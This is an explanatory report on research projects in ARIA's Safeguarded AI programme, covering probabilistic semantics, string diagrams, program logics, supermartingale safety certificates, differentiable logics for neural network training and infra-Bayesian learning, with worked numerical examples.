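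The fastest method, interval arithmetic, needs only one pass, and its bounds are always safe. But it discards the information the names were meant to keep about which unknowns are shared. Consider a bet that pays £10 if pump A fails and costs £10 if pump B fails, when both pumps share one completely unknown failure rate. The expected payoff is exactly zero, but interval arithmetic can only narrow it to between −£5 and £5.

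A rival language, noDice, has no names. Liell-Cock and Staton credit it with state-of-the-art inference, but swapping two unrelated steps in a noDice program can change the answer. That seems a serious drawback for a language in which many teams combine their models. IMP handles only discrete outcomes, not continuous quantities such as voltage. Neither paper deals with the version control that ARIA also wanted.

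### Random functions

Kammar's project addresses a problem with standard probability theory, which works well for random numbers but not for random functions. In the standard theory, a probability space includes a choice of events, the sets of outcomes that can have a probability. A program might draw tomorrow's demand curve at random, as a function from time to megawatts, and then evaluate it at 5 p.m. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of events on the set of all measurable functions between real numbers makes "apply this function to this number" a measurable operation. As a result, a program that uses such functions freely may have no meaning in the standard theory.

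Kammar, Staton and two colleagues introduced quasi-Borel spaces to fix this in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (2017). These spaces start from random draws instead of events. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of permitted maps, each of which turns a real number, the "seed", into an element of X. A probability distribution on X consists of one permitted map and a distribution for the seed.

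For the demand curve, each seed r produces a function fᵣ. The map from r to fᵣ is permitted if fᵣ(x) is measurable in r and x together. Evaluating the curve at 5 p.m. means setting x to 5 p.m., so the definition rules out Aumann's problem.

ARIA wanted Kammar to develop a language for these spaces in which other teams could embed their own formalisms. The closest published result is *A Convenient Fibration for Dependently-Typed Probability Theory* (Ahman, Kammar and Møgelberg, 2026), which extends quasi-Borel spaces to dependent types. These are types that vary with a value. For example, the type of lists of n sensor readings varies with n.

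Ahman and colleagues' main result concerns conditional expectation, the average of one quantity given an observation of another, such as the average load on a line given a thermometer reading. They construct a version that, under standard assumptions, is a measurable function of both the load and the way of observing. A program can therefore take the choice of thermometer as an input, and even make that choice at random.

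This gives programs a meaning but does not compute their answers. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) describes a complementary approach that stays within ordinary spaces and builds explicit probability densities, which sampling algorithms can use directly.

### Drawing probability and logic

Four of the eight projects use string diagrams, which are drawings of boxes joined by wires that follow exact rules. Each box is a process, and the wires are its inputs and outputs. Boxes joined end to end run one after another, and boxes placed side by side run in parallel. An equation between two diagrams lets a mathematician replace one with the other inside any larger diagram, just as equal expressions can be swapped in school algebra.

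The usual setting for probability is a Markov category, in which boxes can be random and wires can be copied or discarded. Copying shows which boxes are random. Rolling a die and copying the result gives two equal numbers, while copying the box and rolling twice usually gives different ones. A box is deterministic exactly when the two procedures agree.

The wires can also show how the two grid components depend on each other. When the storm is a common cause of failure, a modeller draws one box for it and copies its output into both components. Components that fail independently have no wire in common. Staton's account of imprecise probability adds named unknowns to Markov categories, and *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) brings Markov categories into an early form of DOTS.

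Zanasi aims to find complete sets of equations, meaning sets that are enough to prove every true equation between the processes in question. Two models with the same behaviour can then be proved equal by rewriting diagrams, and a simple program could check each step.

Mathematicians already had complete sets of equations for discrete probability and for Gaussian (bell-curve) probability, but not for continuous probability in general. In *Approaching the Continuous from the Discrete* (2025), Zanasi and colleagues approach the general case by adding infinite products to finite probability. For example, an infinite row of fair coin flips, read as binary digits, is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. *A Complete Diagrammatic Calculus for Conditional Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) gives a complete set of equations for a case engineers often meet, where discrete events determine which bell curve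 applies. Electricity demand, for instance, may follow one curve on working days and another on holidays.

Ralph Sarkis and Zanasi also gave diagram equations for a variant of Staton's imprecise probability in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025). Whoever funded the paper, this is the kind of reuse that ARIA hoped to reward.

Sobocinski wants to draw both specifications and models as diagrams. In diagrams for logic, a box represents a relation, such as "line x feeds hospital y". Copying a wire means using a variable twice, joining two wires means their values must be equal, and ending a wire means "there exists". Sobocinski and colleagues wrote *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) to combine these diagrams with probability. In these categories, processes can fail.

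An observation is one such process. Suppose the two grid components are independent, each fails with probability 0.02, and an engineer learns only that they are in the same state. A comparison box keeps the cases where both have failed (probability 0.0004) or both are working (0.9604). In the other cases, which have a total probability of 0.0392, the comparison fails and they are discarded. Dividing 0.0004 by the remaining total of 0.9608 gives the updated probability that both have failed, about 0.00042.

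*Order in Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves that the standard diagrams for relations are a special case of partial Markov categories. This puts probability and logic in one framework, but the logic covers only "and", "equals" and "there exists". The first-order logic that ARIA described also has "not" and "for all". An engineer would need these to write "there is a control room that can reach every circuit breaker".

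### How far apart are two systems?

Equations are too strict for many engineering questions. If a component fails with probability 0.02 and its replacement with probability 0.0201, the two are not equal, but the difference may not matter. Bonchi's project studies distances between behaviours, which measure how different two systems can look to an outside observer.

A distance between models could save a lot of work when a model changes. Suppose a certificate shows that the chance of a blackout is below 1/10,000, and then an engineer replaces one component. If the distance between the old and new models limits the difference in any event's probability to 1/100,000, the chance of a blackout is below 1.1/10,000, and nobody has to redo the original proof. These differences add up, so after 100 such replacements the bound has grown by 1/1,000, ten times the original limit.

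Existing theories of these distances mostly assume that parts of an expression can be copied freely. The example of the die shows why this is awkward for random processes. Bonchi planned to move to a "monoidal" setting, which drops this assumption.

No paper found from 2025 or 2026 is clearly an output of the project. The closest related work is *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026), which gives complete rules for proving bounds on the distance between systems that have several possible next moves but no probabilities attached to them. The paper describes this as a necessary first step towards probabilistic systems, so it does not yet cover the probabilistic case, which ARIA needs for power grids.

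### What can the scheduler see?

The other three teams study programs. People use Hoare logic, the traditional program logic, to prove that every run of a program that finishes ends in an acceptable state. It is less useful for proving that a bug exists, which requires showing that some run goes wrong. Noam Zilberstein, Derek Dreyer and Silva designed *Outcome Logic* (2023) to prove both correctness and the existence of bugs. Its statements describe all of a program's possible results together. For a program that makes random choices, a statement might be "it crashes with probability 0.02 and otherwise returns a correct answer".

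Silva's ARIA project was to extend the logic to programs that are both random and concurrent. In a concurrent program, several threads run at once and a scheduler chooses which goes next. As with the two grid components, the probability of an outcome can depend on whether one uncertain event can influence another. Suppose one thread flips a fair coin, and then the scheduler's choice sets a second variable to heads or tails. The chance that the two match is exactly 1/2 if the scheduler has no access to the coin's result, but could be anything from 0 to 1 if it does.

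Zilberstein, Silva and Joseph Tassarotti study concurrency in *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024), which covers independence, conditioning and invariants (properties that stay true throughout a run). *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) deals with an adversary that must choose without seeing the random results, known as an "oblivious" adversary.

### Programs that wait for each other

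Programs on different machines can also get stuck waiting for messages. A session type lists the messages that a participant sends and receives, in order. A checker can then catch a program that sends a price when its partner expects a name. Yoshida's team has added probabilities to session types. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types*, Junge, Lee and colleagues (2026) give lower bounds on the chance that a system never deadlocks and the chance that no participant waits forever, so even a system that might get stuck can have a guarantee.

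In one example from Junge and colleagues, a worker program moves a counter up or down. Each switch to "down" causes a deadlock with probability 0.1, and each switch to "up" ends the program successfully with probability 0.2. When the worker switches depends on the counter's value, which can grow without limit, so a computer cannot list every state. Junge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether its messages always match.

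Their method ignores the counter and assumes the worst about each decision. Here the worst case is to keep switching, starting with "down". The chance of deadlock, d, then satisfies

> d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × d

because the worker either deadlocks at once or gets through both switches and is back where it began. So d = 5/14, and the program avoids deadlock with probability at least 9/14, or about 0.64. Junge and colleagues proved that bounds found this way hold for the real program under every fair scheduler, roughly one that never neglects a participant forever.

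Their tool, Prose, translates session types into the input language of PRISM, an established program for checking probabilistic models. On a laptop, most of their 12 test cases took about 0.6 seconds, and the slowest took 1.3. For a program that computes factorials, a direct check ran out of memory once the input reached 14, while checking the types still worked at 30.

Treating every decision as hostile can make the bound much lower than the true probability. In the worst case, the running time also grows exponentially with the number of participants. Participants can't join partway through, and messages have to be synchronous, meaning that sender and receiver act together. Real networks have delays, so requiring synchronous messages is a serious restriction for a power grid, and Junge and colleagues plan to lift it.

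ARIA had described a theory that would interpret session types as probabilistic Petri nets. The version published in a November 2026 paper instead uses Markov decision processes, in which someone chooses an action and chance determines its result. The paper credits two ARIA grants, although the project is listed as closed.

### Types that carry a budget

The Kent team wants a type checker to put an upper bound on the average cost of a program that makes random choices. The cost could be time, money or the number of mistakes a learning algorithm makes. The team uses graded modal types, which attach extra information, called a grade, to a type. In this project, the grades describe cost. IMP's lists of unknowns are also grades, and Liell-Cock and Staton encode them in Haskell with an approach that Orchard helped to develop.

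Suppose a program flips a fair coin until it gets heads, and its type gives it a budget of 2 flips. The first flip uses 1, and half the time the program has to start again with a fresh budget of 2. The expected total is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, so the budget is enough. The checker only has to look at one round, although the program could run for any number of rounds.

No 2025 or 2026 paper from the project has turned up, but an earlier system shows where the team started. In *A Modal Type Theory of Expected Cost in Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, Rajani, Barthe and Garg (2024) extended a type system for deterministic programs to programs that make random choices. They proved that the new system, pλ-amor, is sound, meaning that if a program passes the check, its expected cost is within the stated bound. They used it to bound expected costs in several examples from online learning, in which an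 algorithm learns from data as it arrives.

A low average doesn't rule out rare disasters. The coin program needs two flips on average, but about one run in a thousand needs more than ten. For safety, one way around this is to set a program's cost to 1 if someone comes to harm and 0 otherwise. Its expected cost is then the probability of harm, and a type with a budget of 1/10,000 would express the kind of limit that Dalrymple wanted.

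## Which teams work on proving safety and on how agents learn and model the world?

Five of the remaining seven projects develop ways to prove that a system is safe. The other two, led by Vanessa Kosoy and Fernando Rosas, study how agents learn about the world and how much detail a model of it needs. ARIA expected them to produce the following:

| Project lead | Institution | Stated deliverable | Listed status, August 2026 |
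|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Oxford | SAINT, a way to certify AI agents under more than one model and under changing specifications | Active |
| Mirco Giacobbe | Birmingham | A theory of supermartingale certificates for temporal logic | Active |
| Radu Calinescu | York | ULTIMATE, a single framework for building and verifying many kinds of stochastic model | Active |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | Quantitative Predicate Logic, which links specifications of learned components to those of whole systems | Active |
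| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Tensor contraction algorithms for verifying systems that contain neural networks | Closed |
| Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER | Theories of ambiguous online learning and infra-Bayesian regret bounds | Closed |
| Fernando Rosas | Sussex | A theory of how to simplify world models without losing what matters | Active |

### A certificate for a random walk

The risk score that certified the electricity grid earlier was a supermartingale certificate. A smaller example shows why such certificates work.

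A robot on a platform is 10 steps from the edge. Each move takes it one step further away with probability 2/3, or one step closer with probability 1/3. Give every distance x the score V(x) = 2^(−x), which is 1 at the edge and halves with each step away from it. From distance x, the expected score after the next move is

> 2/3 × 2^(−x−1) + 1/3 × 2^(−x+1) = 2^(−x) × (1/3 + 2/3) = 2^(−x)

so the score does not rise on average. Now run the robot many times, and stop any run that reaches the edge. Those runs have a score of 1 and the others have positive scores, so the average score is always at least the share of runs that have reached the edge. The average started at 2^(−10) and never rises. The chance of ever reaching the edge is therefore at most 1/1024.

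Checking V for every distance and any number of moves took one line of algebra. Finding V is harder. For this robot, guessing that V has the form a^x and solving a quadratic equation is enough, but for most systems nobody knows the right form in advance.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, used a computer to search for scores with a chosen form. One test was to bound the probability that a gambler who starts with 10 chips ever goes broke, if each one-chip bet wins with probability 0.51. With an exponential score, like the robot's, the program found an upper bound of 0.671, close to the true value of about 0.670. For the lower bound it used polynomials, which fit less well. Quadratics gave 0.380 in 9 seconds, and polynomials of degree 5 gave 0.621 in 88 seconds.

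Another option is to train a neural network to be the score. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained a network on random runs of a chip design so that the network's output fell whenever the chip took a step towards violating the specification, and never rose otherwise. A solver then checked this condition for every possible state, and any counterexample went back into training. The output can't fall forever, so a network that passes the check proves that the violation never happens. On 194 hardware problems, with time limits of up to five hours, the method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC and 11% more than the leading commercial one. Chip designs suit this approach unusually well because a chip, unlike a power grid, has a design file that is already an exact model of it.

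Ammann wants the programme's software to store neural certificates alongside the world models they certify, and to feed counterexamples from failed checks into the next search.

### Certificates for temporal logic

The robot's certificate covers only one kind of specification, that something bad never happens. Engineers also want to specify that a robot with a low battery eventually recharges, or that a grid returns to normal after every fault. Temporal logic expresses such statements with words like "always", "eventually" and "until".

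Abate, Giacobbe and Roy split the proof of such a specification into two parts. Suppose the gambler has 50 chips and wants to eventually reach at least 100 and stay there, without ever dropping below 10. One certificate shows that the chance of dropping below 10 is less than 0.20. A second shows that a gambler who never drops below 10 is certain to reach at least 100 and stay there. Together they prove that the gambler succeeds with probability at least 0.80. Applying the same method to the gambler's failure gives an upper bound of 0.81 on the probability of success.

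The program can also choose a controller's settings while it looks for the certificate. It met its target in all five control tests, each in less than 13 seconds. These were small examples that required finding the polynomials for only one or two certificates, and the search needs much more computation as the polynomials grow. Abate and colleagues described their certificate as the first to bound the probability of any temporal-logic specification. A month later, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) presented a different certificate and also described it as the first.

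The 2025 method could fail to certify a system that did meet its specification. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, May 2026) removed this limitation for systems with countably many states. One example is a gambler at a casino that lends money without limit, who bets on a fair coin while solvent and on an unfavourable one while in debt. Eventually the gambler stays in debt forever. The earlier method can't prove this because it needs a score that falls on average by some fixed amount with every bet the solvent gambler makes. No such score exists, since the average time until the first debt is infinite.

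The new method needs two simpler facts. A solvent gambler always falls into debt eventually, and a gambler in debt has at least some fixed chance of never getting out, so every gambler eventually stays in debt for good. If the unfavourable coin wins 45% of the time, that fixed chance is at least 2/11. The theorem guarantees that a certificate exists whenever a specification holds with probability 1. When the probability is lower, it guarantees that some certificate comes as close as desired to the true probability. In either case, it does not guarantee that a computer can find the certificate.

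All these results assume a Markov chain whose rules never change, so the next step depends only on the current state. A robot with brakes that wear out fits this assumption only if the state includes the wear.

### When the model may be wrong

The assumption about probabilities matters even more. If the robot on the platform actually moves away from the edge with probability 0.6, its chance of reaching the edge is about 1 in 58, nearly 18 times the certified limit.

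Abate's SAINT project is meant to reduce this dependence on a single model. The platform example shows how that could work, since the score 2^(−x) never rises on average for any probability of moving away between 2/3 and 1, and the same certificate therefore covers a range of robots. ARIA also wanted SAINT to move beyond fixed specifications and to connect exhaustive solvers with statistical guarantees. For example, 459 independent trials without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof, but it needs no model of how the robot works. The trials must, however, resemble the conditions the robot will meet later.

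The 2025 and 2026 supermartingale papers credit the Safeguarded AI programme without naming a project. Abate belongs to both teams, so some of this work may count towards SAINT, but neither paper deals with specifications that change.

### Many models at once

York's ULTIMATE addresses a different problem, which is that one system often needs several kinds of model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that helps someone with restricted mobility put on a coat. The robot has 90 seconds to pick up the coat, so its attempts need a continuous-time model. The dressing needs a model with hidden information, because the robot can't be sure whether the person is comfortable. Two more models describe the camera system that monitors the person and the controller that chooses between a fast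 image classifier and a slower, more accurate one.

These models depend on each other, sometimes in a circle. For example, the controller's choice of classifier affects the accuracy of the monitoring, which in turn affects the controller's choice. ULTIMATE identifies these dependencies, solves the independent models first, and turns each circular dependency into a set of equations.

Another case study, a motion sensor with smart lighting, can illustrate the idea with invented numbers. Suppose the sensor detects an intruder with probability d = 0.5 + 0.4b, where b is the share of time the lights are bright, and detections affect the lights so that b = 0.1 + 0.5d. Solving the two equations together gives d = 0.675. Checking either model alone would require guessing the value that the other determines.

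The tool is open source and uses existing model checkers, including PRISM. It handles six types of stochastic model, and each sample check in five case studies took 0.03 to 3.1 seconds on a laptop. Calinescu and colleagues say that no earlier tool could verify any of these combinations.

Each answer depends on the structure of every model and on numbers estimated from data or expert judgement, such as how often the robot manages to grasp the coat. The models exchange only summary figures, so someone has to explicitly model any common cause of failure, such as poor light that makes the robot both drop the coat and misjudge the person's mood. ULTIMATE returns a probability instead of a certificate, so its users have to trust the software that calculated it.

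### Training a network to meet a specification

People write specifications as statements that are true or false, but training a neural network means gradually reducing a number, called the loss. A differentiable logic turns each requirement into a loss that gets lower as the network comes closer to meeting it, and has rules for combining losses when requirements are joined by "and" or "or".

The obvious rule for "and" is to take the larger loss. If two requirements have losses of 3 and 2, the result is 3. But small improvements to the second requirement then make no difference, so training ignores it. Komendantskaya and Atkey's team uses a smoother rule in its Quantitative Linear Logic:

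> loss(A and B) = log(e^(p × loss(A)) + e^(p × loss(B))) / p

With p = 1, the combined loss is about 3.31, and the first requirement receives 73% of the training signal and the second 27%. As p grows, the rule approaches the simple maximum. Unlike the maximum, though, it doesn't give "A and A" exactly the same loss as "A". Earlier researchers had proved that no rule can keep those two losses equal, allow requirements to be grouped in any order and always send a signal to both requirements.

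Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that if a specification has loss L, the logic assigns it a degree of truth of e^(−L). A loss of 0.7, for example, corresponds to a degree of about 0.5. Earlier results mostly explained what a loss of exactly zero meant, which is little help because training almost never reaches zero. The paper also shows that proofs in the logic never need intermediate lemmas, a standard sign that a logic is well behaved. Janis Bailitis has since formalised the logic in a proof assistant, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which ARIA partly funded, does similar work for differentiable logics more generally.

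The tests are encouraging. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers with this logic and its rivals, then checked the results with a separate program, Marabou.

| Specification | Quantitative Linear Logic | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a handwritten digit do not spoil its classification | 46.0% of cases verified | 10.4% or less |
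| Small changes to a picture of clothing do not spoil its classification | 23.2% | 10.4% or less |
| Small changes do not make the network confuse clothing with footwear | 97.4% | 31.0% |

Results for the digits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Training with the logic makes a proof more likely, but more than half of the digit cases remained unverified, so verification is still needed after training. Each proof covers only changes up to a fixed size around one image. It requires no assumptions about probabilities, but gives no guarantee for digits unlike those in the test.

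The theory does not yet include "for all" and "there exists", which the "Predicate" in the project's name implies. It covers only statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that adding "for all" and "there exists" often means losing either completeness or the smoothness that training requires. The experiments replace "for all" with a search for the worst nearby image. The project has also not yet connected the theory to specifications of whole machines.

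Gogioso planned to verify networks using tensor contraction, a technique from quantum physics. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices. Contracting two tensors means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products over the shared indices, as in matrix multiplication. A safety question can be expressed as tensors if its variables have finitely many values. Each rule becomes a table with a 1 for every permitted combination of values and a 0 for the rest. Contracting all the tables counts the ways in which an allowed input leads to an unsafe output, so a count of zero proves safety for that model.

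The order of the contractions can greatly change the amount of computation needed, as *Optimizing Tensor Network Contraction Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Take three matrices of sizes 1000 × 2, 2 × 1000 and 1000 × 2. Starting with the first two takes 4 million multiplications in total, while starting with the last two takes 8,000. "Hyper-optimised" methods search for a good order automatically. *Hyper-optimized approximate contraction of tensor networks with arbitrary geometry* (2022) cites several earlier uses of tensor networks for logic and counting problems, so the idea was plausible, but no publication from Gogioso's project has turned up.

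### Learning when hypotheses are incomplete

Kosoy's project studies agents that must learn their model of the world as they go. In the usual theory, a learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of its environment, and the guarantees depend on one of them being true. This is unworkable for a robot in a hospital, because a complete description would have to include everyone in the building.

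An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of what happens. It gives a set of probability distributions, as in imprecise probability, and assumes nothing about how the environment selects among them, so the selection may be the worst one for the agent. Suppose the robot arrives on time with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 if it takes the north corridor, and between 0.3 and 1 if it takes the south one, depending on what people do. The north corridor has the better worst case, so a robot that knew these ranges could take it and expect at least 600 on-time arrivals in 1,000 trips. A robot that has to learn the ranges will probably do worse at first. Its regret is how far its number of on-time arrivals falls short of 600.

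Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved limits on this regret. For an agent that faces T episodes, each with H steps, in a world with S states and A actions, their limit is roughly

> H × √(S³ × A × T)

The previous limit grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T, where T is the number of episodes. If T rises a millionfold, the new limit grows 1,000-fold and the old one 10,000-fold. The new limit depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only after many episodes. For a simpler class of problems, Appel and Kosoy also improved on the limit in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), replacing the square of the model class's dimension with the dimension itself.

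At least one hypothesis on the list must still be true, but it can now be vague about people, which is a much more realistic assumption. The algorithm's main practical weakness is that it takes too much computing time to be useful on large problems. It was an open question whether a fast algorithm could match its limit for these episodic problems. Low regret, like a low average cost, also doesn't rule out a disaster in a single episode.

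*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent. On four simple two-option problems, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when both had the same complete hypotheses, as the theory predicts. It has an advantage when the hypotheses leave something unspecified.

The project's other subject is ambiguous online learning, in which a learner makes predictions but not decisions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers a learner that predicts a car's motion without assuming anything about the driver. A parked car might stay still or pull away, but it can't be doing 100 miles an hour a second later. The learner therefore predicts a set of possible outcomes. A prediction is correct if it includes what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out, so predicting every outcome is incorrect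 whenever that hypothesis rules any out.

A learner may never discover that its prediction was too broad. For example, if one of 100 lamps is always on and the others may be on or off, seeing a lamp on does not show whether it is the one that is always on. An ordinary online learner with 100 hypotheses needs to make at most six mistakes, but here the number can reach 99.

Kosoy proved that every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups, according to how many mistakes the best possible learner makes over N predictions. The number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly with √N, or grows in proportion to N. For a million predictions, the middle case means around a thousand mistakes, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Ordinary online learning has no middle case. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and that there are finitely many possible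 outcomes, and it does not cover noise.

### How much detail does a world model need?

Rosas asks which details a world model can leave out. For example, developers might test an AI agent before release in a simulated building where one door has a keypad that locks permanently after three wrong codes. There are nearly a trillion ways to enter three wrong four-digit codes in a row, but the simulation only has to store the number of wrong codes so far, from zero to three. Two histories can share a state if, whatever the agent does next, they lead to the same probabilities for everything it will observe. Merging all such histories gives the coarsest model that still predicts as well as the full history allows.

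This approach comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics and information theory that studies the structure of patterns. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri applied it to testing AI agents in *AI in a vat* (2025), which ARIA supported. They found a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, so no single world model is best for every purpose. A model with very few states may need little computation but be hard for an auditor to understand, which matters because the programme relies on people auditing its models.

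ARIA also wanted Rosas to develop a theory of "leaky" abstractions. In software engineering, an abstraction leaks when details it should hide affect the result. For example, if the keypad sometimes misreads codes typed too quickly, counting wrong codes is no longer quite enough. The simpler model may still be useful if its error at each step has a known limit, but these errors can add up over a long simulation, as they do when engineers replace one grid component after another.

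The group's later work has several funders. *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026) examines how transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent agents that interact. It credits ARIA with supporting one author. The UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving funded Rosas's work on it.
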